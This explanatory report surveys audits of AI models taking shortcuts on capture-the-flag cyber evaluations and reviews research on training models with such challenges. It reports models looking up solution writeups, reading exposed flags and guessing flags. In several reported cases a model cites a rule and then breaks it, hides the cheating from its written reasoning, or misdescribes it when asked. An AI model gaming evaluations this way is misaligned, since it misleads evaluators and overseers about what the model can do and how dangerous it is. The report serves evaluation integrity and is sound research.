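A model may reach the flag in a way the challenge's author did not intend, even when the challenge is new to the model. The flag check can't detect this, so someone has to examine the record of the attempt. Several groups have done so since 2025, and their estimates of how often models take shortcuts range from 0.3% of attempts to a third.

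Most of these groups call the behaviour cheating, but they define it differently. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts any solution as cheating if it works only because the test fails to measure what it should. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a narrower definition, which requires the model to break a rule or act outside the task's scope. AISI adds that the word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

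### Lookups, exposed flags and unintended effects

The simplest shortcut is to look up the solution. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a compiled program and remarked that the problem was complex. It then searched for the challenge by name, downloaded the official writeups and found the flag in a solution script. Unlike remembering an answer from training, looking one up during a test is possible even if the challenge was published after the model's training ended.

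A model can also find the flag in the test's own files. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in its copy of Cybench accidentally contained a flag, and that models had found it. These cases can be hard to tell from real solves, because reading a file is often the last step of a genuine attack. The model has solved the challenge if it broke into the target and read the flag there, but not if it read the flag on the machine the tester gave it to work on.

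Other shortcuts produce the effect the checker tests for without using the intended weakness. CAISI found several on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in real software. In one task, the model had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the checker accepted the result.

Many attempted shortcuts fail. Every model in CAISI's Cybench records tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Models also sometimes go beyond the boundaries of a test to get a flag, so testers have to secure the systems around the test.

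### Why the audits disagree

CAISI searched the records of tests it had already run. It used a language model to flag possible shortcuts, and people checked the successful ones. Hamin and Edelman report that a shortcut produced the solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and at least 4.8% of those from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, an audit called Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts (3.4%).

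In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked tried to take shortcuts in its cyber tests. It used a language model to review the records and says this reviewer may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

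Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found much higher rates on 23 Cybench challenges when they gave the models no instructions about shortcuts.

| Audit | Test | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench | Attempts that a shortcut solved | 0.3% |
| CAISI | Internal CVE-Bench | Attempts that a shortcut solved | 4.8% |
| Meerkat | Cybench | Successes that used a shortcut | 3.4% |
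| AISI | AISI's cyber tests | Attempts in which the model tried a shortcut | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench challenges | Attempts in which the model tried a shortcut | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 23 Cybench challenges | Successes in which the model tried a shortcut | 37.1% |

The percentages measure different things. Suppose a model finds the flag in 40 of 100 attempts, using a shortcut in four of those 40, and also tries a shortcut in ten of the failed attempts. CAISI's measure would give 4% (4 of 100 attempts), Meerkat's 10% (4 of 40 successes) and AISI's 14% (14 of 100 attempts).

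The gap is smaller when both rates use the same denominator. Kouremetis and colleagues found 78 successes that involved a shortcut in 506 attempts, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate on Cybench. They also counted shortcuts more loosely. If a model searched for a writeup and then found the flag, they counted the success as involving a shortcut even if the search had returned nothing. CAISI counted only successes in which the shortcut produced the solution.

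Internet access probably explains much of the remaining difference. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model tools for searching the web and reading pages, and 161 of the 167 attempts that took a shortcut involved the web. In its Cybench records, CAISI found only four solves in which a model reached a writeup, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and these models used the command line or Python to do so. Most of the other models in those records were older or weaker, which may also have kept the rate down. *CTFusion* recorded dozens of copied flags once its scaffold had a search tool.

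Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other testers' standard instructions may already have discouraged shortcuts. This may help explain AISI's results, because AISI's tasks have rules. When Kouremetis and colleagues added their own rules, the rate in their tests fell to 18.6% with a mild instruction and 8.5% with a strict one, which is close to AISI's range. The suggestion doesn't explain CAISI's low rate on Cybench, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the instructions had not forbidden models to look up flags or walkthroughs.

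The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of shortcuts. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so CAISI's 4.8% is partly a result of how those tasks were built. In the Dreadnode study, five of the 23 challenges account for 40 of the 78 successes that used a shortcut. A different selection from Cybench could have given a much lower rate.

None of these figures supports a general claim about how often models cheat. News reports have also blurred the difference between trying to cheat and succeeding, as in The Next Web's headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI counted attempts. It says that people review the records behind its published scores to stop shortcuts from inflating them, and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful shortcut has got past this review.

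### The same challenges with three sets of instructions

Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 challenges they classed as medium difficulty, 13 of which were in cryptography. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three conditions, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. The baseline instructions did not mention shortcuts. The standard instructions were to exploit the actual weakness, and not to read the flag from the test's files or search for the solution. The severe instructions listed the forbidden actions in more detail, with a warning that the team was monitoring the test and would fail any attempt that used them.

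This produced 1,518 records. The team excluded 23 of them because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard instruction.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, read every record and looked for shortcuts. Searching for a general technique was acceptable, but searching for the challenge's name with a word such as "writeup" was not. Because Sonnet 4.6 missed evidence in records longer than about 100 messages, the team added a program that searched for suspicious patterns. Sonnet 4.6 reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled any disagreements that remained. The team didn't separately measure how accurate Sonnet 4.6 was as a judge.

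| Measure | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts with a shortcut | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successes with a shortcut | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models tried a shortcut at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no challenges. Some models' pass rates were several times their clean solve rates. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, two of them cleanly, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed nine, three of them cleanly.

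Cheating may not explain the whole gap between the two baseline rates, though the team says it does. Some of the models may have searched without success and then solved the challenge themselves. The clean solve rate counts only solves with no sign of a shortcut, so it can be lower than the share of attempts in which the model solved the challenge itself.

The instructions reduced web lookups but not searches of the test's own files. Attempts that used the web fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe instruction, while attempts that searched the test's files rose from 15 to 20. That increase is small, but seven models that had not searched the files at baseline did so under the severe instruction, so models may have been replacing one shortcut with another.

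Eight models still succeeded at least once by using a shortcut under the severe instruction. In seven cases, a model referred to the rule and then broke it. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, spent about 145 messages on a cryptography challenge, found a writeup and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, still without a solution, it opened the writeup and used the answer.

Neither this study nor AISI's found that more capable models were more likely to take shortcuts. AISI thinks the way developers train their models has a large effect.

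### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the rule

Claude Opus 4.8's results show how much an instruction can change the clean solve rate. The published percentages imply these outcomes for its 23 challenges.

| Instruction | Clean solve | Pass with a shortcut | Failure with a shortcut | Failure without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Severe | 14 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

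At baseline, Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges (83%), but only eight cleanly (35%). Under the standard instruction it solved 20 cleanly, so the baseline clean count understated what the model could do. Those 20 must include at least eight of the 11 challenges it had passed with a shortcut at baseline, because it failed to solve only three.

A shortcut therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the skill. Opus 4.8 often seems to have looked up the answer because that was easier. Subtracting shortcuts from its baseline score would have made the model look much weaker than it was, a serious mistake in a test meant to judge how dangerous it could be. It would also have changed the ranking, since Opus 4.8 came eighth by clean solves at baseline but first under the standard instruction.

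In three of the cryptography challenges, by contrast, models submitted the correct flag in 37 of 195 attempts across the three conditions, but only one of those solves was clean. The shortcuts probably concealed a lack of skill, or at least an inability to finish within 30 minutes. In two other challenges, models submitted the correct flag 20 times at baseline with no clean solves, but produced nine clean solves under the severe instruction. The only way to tell these cases apart was to stop the models from using the shortcut and see what they did instead.

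It is less clear why Opus 4.8 solved six fewer challenges under the severe instruction than under the standard one. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition. To estimate the effect of chance, the team looked at challenges where a model took no shortcut in either of two conditions. The result still changed 18.9% of the time, so they advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four challenges or fewer.

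The severe instruction prohibits reading flag files directly, and some models may have taken this to include files on the target, which they were supposed to read. The team says the instructions had no measurable downside, and the average clean solve rate supports this, since it fell only from 36.0% to 34.4%. For an individual model, though, a strict rule may prevent legitimate work as well as shortcuts, and CAISI warns that rules can be too restrictive for this reason.

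### Tracing where each flag came from

Milner and colleagues looked for evidence that the model had carried out an attack, rather than for forbidden actions. Their tool, CTF-ABACUS, puts the steps of an attempt in order and identifies the first real exploit, the first appearance of the flag and the first submission. It classes the attempt as a genuine solve if the flag appears in the target's output after an exploit, and treats the exploit as undemonstrated if the flag appears without one.

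Sometimes the flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, and people then decide how the model got it. In the earlier worked example, a model could decode `flag{owl}` from the nine numbers by doing the arithmetic in its reasoning, without running a program. The researchers would class that flag as derived, and one the model wrote from memory as recalled.

The team applied the tool to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box and CTFTiny, a small set of university-level challenges. The models recovered 1,056 flags.

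| Evidence for the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 72.9% |
| Derivation that a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The share with a demonstrated exploit ranged from 62% to 87% across the four benchmarks. Some of the rest were also legitimate, since a model that derives a flag correctly has used the intended skill. The share with neither a demonstrated exploit nor a correct derivation was lowest on CTFTiny, at 8.6%, and highest on Cybench, at 31.0%.

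Milner and colleagues found that most of the unsupported flags had been directly exposed (151 cases), while the model had remembered the flag or looked it up in only 17. Kouremetis and colleagues found almost the reverse, with web lookups far outnumbering searches of the test's files. The difference is probably due to the scaffolds. Milner and colleagues used D-CIPHER in its default form, which has no web search tool, so models had less opportunity to look up answers. The most common shortcut in an audit may therefore depend more on the available tools than on the models.

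Exposure also depended on what each model did. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. In 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, some flags were captured with a demonstrated exploit and others without one. Removing a few faulty challenges would therefore not have solved the problem.

Counting only flags with a demonstrated exploit lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two are unrelated, was 0.60 overall. With six models, that could mean, for example, that the leader fell to fourth place and the bottom two swapped. The correlation was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on Hack The Box. With so few models, small differences in score can change these correlations a lot. The new scores also exclude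 derived flags, so they don't necessarily rank skill better.

### How far to trust the judges

CTF-ABACUS relies on language models to judge which step, if any, was a real exploit. Milner and colleagues used two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to detect any bias a judge had towards models from its own developer. Their main results use the judgements of Opus 4.8, which was also one of the six models tested.

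Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. If those error rates hold for the whole set, about 50 of the 770 "genuine solve" verdicts were wrong, and about 20 of the cases judged undemonstrated were genuine solves. Correcting these errors would lower the share with a demonstrated exploit from 72.9% to about 70%. The judges' errors would therefore change the overall result little, but the sample is small, and errors could be more common on a particular benchmark.

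The judges also worked without the intended solutions. CAISI found that its reviewing models often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, particularly in CTF challenges, and became much more reliable when given writeups and solution files. Solutions to very easy challenges are hard even for people to judge. If the intended solution is to find readable text inside a file, little distinguishes an exploit from an exposed flag.

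Simpler checks don't work as well. Milner and colleagues tried looking only at the command that first produced the flag. This marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those with a demonstrated exploit, so it barely distinguished the two groups. The same command can reveal an exposed flag in one attempt and be the last step of a long analysis in another.

Asking the model is unreliable too. When AISI asked models about their shortcuts, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

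### When looking something up is normal work

Security professionals and attackers often look things up, so calling a web search cheating can seem unreasonable, especially in the baseline condition of the Dreadnode study, where the model had a search tool and no rule against using it.

CAISI decides which uses of the internet are legitimate by considering what information would be available in the situation the test is supposed to imitate. It found that models used the internet mostly to install software, but also to consult documentation and, for cryptography challenges, a public database of factored numbers. CAISI considers all of these uses legitimate. A competition writeup is different because it explains how to break the exact target, and someone attacking a company's custom-built website would not normally find a published explanation like that.

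One of the Dreadnode examples is borderline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a website, then searched for the challenge by name. It found a writeup that explained the trick it had missed, adapted the method, and captured the flag. The result shows some skill, because the model had to understand the trick to use it, but it did not do the hard part of the challenge, which was finding the trick.

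Milner and colleagues report a clearer case. Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target of a Cybench challenge, so it read the flag in a writeup in the organisers' public files, without attacking anything. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes such results as retrieval rather than reasoning.

The objection is stronger for known flaws in widely used software. Attackers can often find a public description of such a flaw, or even a working exploit, and a test that forbids looking these up will understate what they could do with a model's help. CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. Its revised rules for CVE-Bench allow a model to download the software's source code but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. A score under those rules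 measures whether the model can work out an exploit for itself, not how easily someone could break into an unpatched server using the model and a search engine.

### Blocking shortcuts

CAISI now limits internet access in its cyber tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. It also states the rules more clearly, and recommends that testers discard attempts that break them or, if violations are common, score them as failures. Scoring violations as failures stops a model from gaining by ignoring the rules, but it can also produce the error described above, since it would have given Opus 4.8 a score of 8 out of 23 at baseline.

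Security tests are unusually hard to protect because, as Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, the skill a model needs to take a shortcut is often the same skill the test measures. A model that is good at finding weaknesses may find one in the test environment before it finds the one in the target. They argue that the test environment must be more secure than the target, and that testers should not rely on the model's willingness to follow rules.

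One suggestion is to plant random strings in places that a model has no legitimate reason to look. If one of these strings appears in a model's answer, the tester knows the score is unreliable. Another is to run a trial before the real test in which a model is told to cheat. If it can't break the test environment after spending, say, $10,000, the tester has some reason to trust scores from cheaper attempts.

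Outsiders usually can't tell how thoroughly a developer has checked its scores. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from seven developers. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had tested their models' cyber abilities, but none reported auditing those results for shortcuts. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic did describe such an audit for programming tests, and it excluded the affected attempts from the scores. The developers may have checked their cyber results without saying so, but readers can't work out the clean solve rate from the pass rate alone.

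## What happened when models were trained on these challenges

Training on capture-the-flag challenges raises a model's score on similar challenges. Researchers have less often tested whether the skill carries over to other kinds of hacking, and the results so far are mixed. A high score on a type of challenge that the model has practised is also weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar type.

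### Before language models

In *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020), Zennaro and Erdődi asked how far reinforcement learning could get with a program that started with almost no knowledge of hacking. They used simulations that were much simpler than competition challenges. In one, a server had 64 ports (the numbered points through which other computers connect to it), one of which led to a flawed service. The program could scan the server to find that port or launch a ready-made attack on any port. It lost a point for most actions and gained 100 for capturing the flag.

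The flaw moved to a different port in each game, so memorising the answer didn't help. After about 200 games, the program had learned to scan first and then attack the port the scan identified. A person would see this strategy at once, but the program had no information about what each action meant. In a harder version, a simulated defender could notice the scan and move the service. When the defender always did this, the program could do no better than guess.

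The program kept a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. Even a simulated server with four ports, five services and four possible inputs had roughly 2.6 million situations, so Zennaro and Erdődi added a situation to the table only when the program encountered it. In a website challenge, they also told the program to treat all files alike. The program had to choose the right input field from a short list but never had to work out what to type into it.

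Sample solutions greatly reduced the amount of practice the program needed. With 100 sample solutions and 100 practice games, it did as well as a program that had played almost 2,000 games without examples, and with 500 sample solutions it matched one that had played 100,000. Zennaro and Erdődi concluded that learning by trial and error alone was possible in principle but that some prior knowledge might be necessary in practice. Language models already have such knowledge because their training text covers ports, ciphers and file permissions, and they can also write their own commands.

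### Practice on generated challenges

Muzsai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on the easy challenges in their generated cryptography set. The trained model solved 88% of the easy test challenges at least once in eight attempts.

The model's score before training is less clear. The paper's introduction gives 35%, while its results tables imply 10%. The 10% covers all 50 test challenges, including the hard ones, so 35% may be the fairer figure to compare with 88%. The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the challenges in at least five of the eight attempts.

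Part of the improvement came from better use of tools. At first, the model often wrote code that would have found the flag, but made up an answer instead of running it. During training, the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 of about 250 steps. The share of answers in the correct format doubled to nearly 80% within 50 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag rose more slowly, from 10% to 30%. A model that learns to run its code becomes more useful without necessarily learning any cryptography.

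Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, also generated their training challenges. They studied privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on a computer tries to gain full control of it. The flag is a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read. They trained Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, first to imitate a larger model's successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. The test had 12 scenarios, each run ten times with a limit of 20 rounds per run.

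| Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

With a limit of five rounds, the small model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. Training it cost an estimated $121. Training also made the model less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When Normann and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with minimal ones, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42% to 22%, while the trained model's stayed at about 90%.

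### Imitating successful attempts

Zhuo and colleagues trained their CTF-Dojo models only by imitation. The models learned from records of successful attempts by two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, and did not attempt any challenges themselves during training. The team left online reinforcement learning for future work. The larger models solved 274 of the 658 challenges and produced 1,006 successful attempts. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two attempts per challenge and excluded very long ones, which gave them 486 records.

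They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on these records. The two smaller models each gained 5.6 percentage points, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, gained 9.9. Milner and colleagues cite a gain of up to 11.6 points, but the CTF-Dojo paper now gives 9.9. The table shows the largest model's pass@1, and its last column multiplies each gain by the number of challenges.

| Benchmark | Challenges tested | Before | After | Extra solves |
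|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 16 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 11 |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 5 |
| All three | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 32 |

Half of the additional exercises the model solved were written for school pupils. It gained fewer solves on the other two benchmarks, but more than doubled its score on each.

The trained model scored slightly higher than the two models it had imitated, which scored 30.3% and 24.5%. It came close to the 33.4% scored by Cyber-Zero, an earlier model trained on 9,464 synthetic attempts that were generated without running the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence for training on attempts verified by a flag. A more direct test would compare training on 486 verified attempts with training on 486 unverified ones.

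Zhuo and colleagues gave the larger models writeups, with the flags removed, for the challenges that had them. In a comparison of six models, this raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. They removed the writeups from the records before training.

Normann and colleagues found that a teacher model's attempts made worse training data when the teacher could see the solution. They collected equal numbers of successful attempts from the same teacher with and without access to the solution. They then removed the solution from the aided attempts and kept the teacher's full reasoning in both sets. A small model trained on the unaided attempts solved 73.2% of a separate set of generated challenges, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the aided attempts. A teacher that can see the solution may skip the exploration that a student needs to learn, or take steps that make no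 sense without the solution.

The two findings are compatible. Writeups can provide examples for challenges that would otherwise have none, but unaided solutions seem to make better training material if a developer already has enough of them.

### How far the skill carried over

Muzsai and colleagues trained one version of their model with hints about the solution, one without hints, and one with hints only in the first half of training. They tested all three on 120 picoCTF challenges and 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions. The scores are pass@8. Where the paper gives conflicting figures for the untrained model, the table shows both.

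| Version | Easy generated challenges | picoCTF | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% or 35% | 7% or 10% | 4% |
| No hints | 88% | 8% | 3% |
| Hints throughout | 90% | 18% | 4% |
| Hints at first | 90% | 18% | 19% |

The three trained versions did almost equally well on the kind of challenge they had practised, but only one improved on both of the other tests. A developer could not have predicted which one from the practised-challenge scores in the first column alone.

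The other tests also have problems. Of the 120 picoCTF challenges, 95 came with files that the agent could not process efficiently, which left little room for improvement. The multiple-choice scores are far below chance, since eight random guesses at a question with eight options and one right answer would include the right one about 66% of the time. The questions used the same instructions as the flag challenges, so the scores may be low mostly because the models failed to give an answer the checker could accept. The rise from 4% to 19% is therefore weak evidence that the model knew more about cryptography.

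The privilege-escalation study separates familiar from unfamiliar weaknesses more clearly. Ten of the 12 test scenarios used a type of weakness from training, but Normann and colleagues had kept the specific programs, passwords and file locations out of the training challenges. The trained model succeeded in all 100 runs of these scenarios, so it had learned methods that worked on new examples.

Training excluded one type of weakness, which involves escaping from a container. The trained model succeeded in only two of ten runs on it. It recognised the weakness every time and usually gained full control of a container, but rarely went on to control the host computer. The weakness was not especially hard for other models. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, succeeded in all ten runs.

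The overall score of 93.3% depends heavily on how many scenarios resembled the training. If half the scenarios had used new types of weakness, and the model had succeeded in 20% of those runs, its score would have been about 60%. This estimate is based on a single scenario, because the untrained model could already solve the only other scenario without a close match in training.

### Training on known flaws in real software

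Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 to trigger known flaws, as in CyberGym, because many cases are available. The paper *MiMo-V2.6* also describes this skill as the foundation for writing exploits, escalating privileges and solving capture-the-flag challenges, which suggests Xiaomi expected the training to help with those tasks too.

With so many tasks, people cannot review every verdict, so the automatic checker has to be right. A wrong verdict in a test changes the score by one task, but in training it also changes the model. Accepting an unrelated crash makes the model more likely to look for whichever crash is easiest to cause, and rejecting a correct input makes it less likely to use a method that worked.

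More attempts won't necessarily correct the problem. If a checker makes the same mistake every time a task comes up, each attempt reinforces it. The damage can be greatest on hard tasks, where a wrongly accepted crash may be the only "success" in its group of attempts and so gets the most weight. These effects follow from how the training works, and Xiaomi gives them as a reason for its stricter check.

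The results show large gains on the practised task and smaller ones further away from it.

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a known flaw) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | Not given |
| ExploitBench (exploit a browser flaw in stages) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym (turn a crash into an attack) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

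Flash, the smaller of the two new models, scores slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym but gets only about a third of Pro's score on ExploitGym. The two would look equally capable from their CyberGym scores alone.

The table can't show how much of the improvement came from security training. Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks, and MiMo-V2.6 differs from MiMo-V2.5 in many other ways. Xiaomi corrected some of CyberGym's tasks, so its scores on that benchmark may not be comparable with other developers'.

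Xiaomi's experiment with a smaller model isolates the effect better. Xiaomi first trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to imitate MiMo on a mixture of tasks, which raised the smaller model's score on Xiaomi's own flaw-reproduction test from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 flaws then raised the score to 47.0. But the test tasks were the same kind as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the model also improved at exploitation or competition challenges.

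### When training and test challenges overlap

A model that has practised on a challenge has a greater advantage than one that has read a writeup, because training directly rewarded the steps that led to the flag. If 40 of a benchmark's 200 challenges were in the training data, a model that solves 95% of those but only 50% of the new ones will score 59% overall.

Removing training challenges that also appear in the test benchmarks prevents this. Zhuo and colleagues found three in their collection and removed them. They did not measure how much keeping those challenges would have raised the scores, so the size of the effect can only be inferred for challenges of this kind.

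Similar challenges are harder to screen out than exact copies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on public challenges from CSAW, SekaiCTF, Google's contest and other competitions. NYU CTF Bench also draws on CSAW, and Cybench draws on SekaiCTF. The team dropped a few Cybench challenges that were also in its other sets, but the rest may still resemble the training challenges because a competition's writers often reuse ideas.

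Wallace and colleagues trained on high-school, university and uncategorised challenges, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, which is a common precaution against training for too long but makes the Cybench score less independent. When a team picks the version of a model that scores best on a benchmark, that score may be partly due to luck and will tend to overstate the model's ability. Scores on the professional challenges avoid this problem because the team did not use them to decide when to stop.

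Some of what a model learns may also be specific to its scaffold, the software around the model. Xiaomi trained the small MiMo model on programming tasks using four scaffolds, then tested it with those four and three new ones. On one of Xiaomi's own tests, scores rose by an average of 7.4 points with the familiar scaffolds and 3.9 with the new ones. On SWE-bench Pro, a public programming benchmark, both gains were about 2 points. These results are for programming, not security.

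### Learning the wrong lesson

Training can go on too long even if the flag check never makes a mistake. Normann and colleagues trained four copies of their model for 1,000 steps, each with a different reward, and tested them every 100 steps on generated challenges held out of training. One copy earned a reward only for success. The others also earned a bonus for using fewer rounds, taking less time, or both.

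| Reward | Best version | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| Bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| Bonus for less time | 90% | 87% |
| Both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

In every case, success on the training challenges stayed high while success on the new ones fell. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so chance could explain the smaller drops, but probably not the fall from 90% to 75%. Models with the bonus for fewer rounds often tried a familiar attack before looking for signs that it would work. Normann and colleagues think this explains the larger drop, since an attack that works in the training challenges may fail on an unfamiliar computer.

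This is direct evidence that security training can teach a habit that earns rewards without improving the wider skill. It doesn't show that training teaches models to find leaked flags. That risk is still an inference from the fact that the flag check rewards a correct flag however the model got it.

Milner and colleagues found no evidence of a legitimate solution for about 16% of the recovered flags in their audit. If the same share applied to CTF-Dojo, nearly 80 of its 486 training records would lack such evidence. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the two studies used different models and challenges.

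The best evidence about shortcuts during training comes from programming tasks. Xiaomi's models sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the fix. Before the main training run, Xiaomi had an AI agent search the training environments for such openings and closed the ones it found, repeating this until the agent could find no more. Reviewers still detected shortcuts during training, though in fewer than 2% of attempts. A model could take a similar shortcut in a capture-the-flag challenge if the flag was left in the challenge's files.

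### What developers disclose

OpenAI's account of its experiment is unusually explicit for a leading developer. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training to estimate what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could do with the model after its release. Even after this training, it did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 on the company's tests. Wallace and colleagues described applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to an interactive security task the year before Normann and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so.

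OpenAI named some of the competitions it trained on, the difficulty levels and the set it held back. It published only high-level details of the method and did not release the trained models. The experiment also doesn't show whether OpenAI's commercial models were trained on similar challenges, which readers would need to know to interpret those models' scores.

Xiaomi disclosed more about the security training of a model it released for general use, including the type of task, its share of training and the rule for checking answers. It also published about 1,000 of its security training tasks. But interpreting the model's CyberGym score of 94% also requires knowing whether the model trained on flaws that are in the test. Both CyberGym and Xiaomi's training tasks draw on OSS-Fuzz records, so they could overlap unless Xiaomi removed the shared flaws.

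## How solving challenges differs from attacking real systems

A model that cleanly solves an unfamiliar challenge has exploited a weakness that someone left for players to find. Breaking into a company usually takes much more, though some parts can be easier. Researchers have built tests that add real software, an opposing team or a whole network. Since autumn 2026, there has also been evidence from attackers who use AI.

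### A challenge beside an intrusion

A gang that wants to extort money from a retailer has to choose which one, then look for a way into systems that may not have one. The first computer it gets into probably holds nothing valuable, so it collects passwords there and moves on to other computers until it finds the customer records. Meanwhile, it has to keep the company's security staff from noticing it and shutting it out. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, an attack with many stages can take an expert weeks or months.

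| | Typical challenge | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Certain to exist | May not exist, or may be out of reach |
| Target | A few files or one server | Many computers and large programs |
| Finish | A correct flag | The intruder decides what is enough |
| Defenders | None | May block the intruder or repair the weakness |
| Failed attempts | Free | May raise an alarm |
| Choice of target | The tester's | The intruder's |
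| Access | Needed for a moment | Often needed for days or weeks |

Most of these differences make the challenge easier. A player who has found nothing after five hours still knows that there is something to find, and can guess what kind from the challenge's category. There are only a few files, so the player can read all of them. Finding the flag also confirms that the attack worked, whereas an intruder who finds a database may not know whether it is the right one.

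Length matters because errors add up. A model that succeeds at 95% of individual steps, and can't recover from a failure, would complete a 32-step chain only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can often retry or take another route, but it has to notice the mistake first. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle single tasks well but fail to put them in order or fix their own errors. Claude Mythos Preview, which had a perfect score on Cybench, fully completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's scenarios, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

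Attacks on real systems also risk detection. A model can try thousands of passwords in a container without consequence, but doing so on a monitored network could expose it immediately. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring, limited realism and limited complexity among the weaknesses of CTF tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares two OpenAI models on short tasks, suggests that stealth can lag behind the skills that challenges usually test.

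| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Two models from one developer are too few to establish a trend. But a tester who measured only attacks and exploits would have reported a clear improvement and missed that evasion had hardly changed.

### Where a challenge can be harder than the real thing

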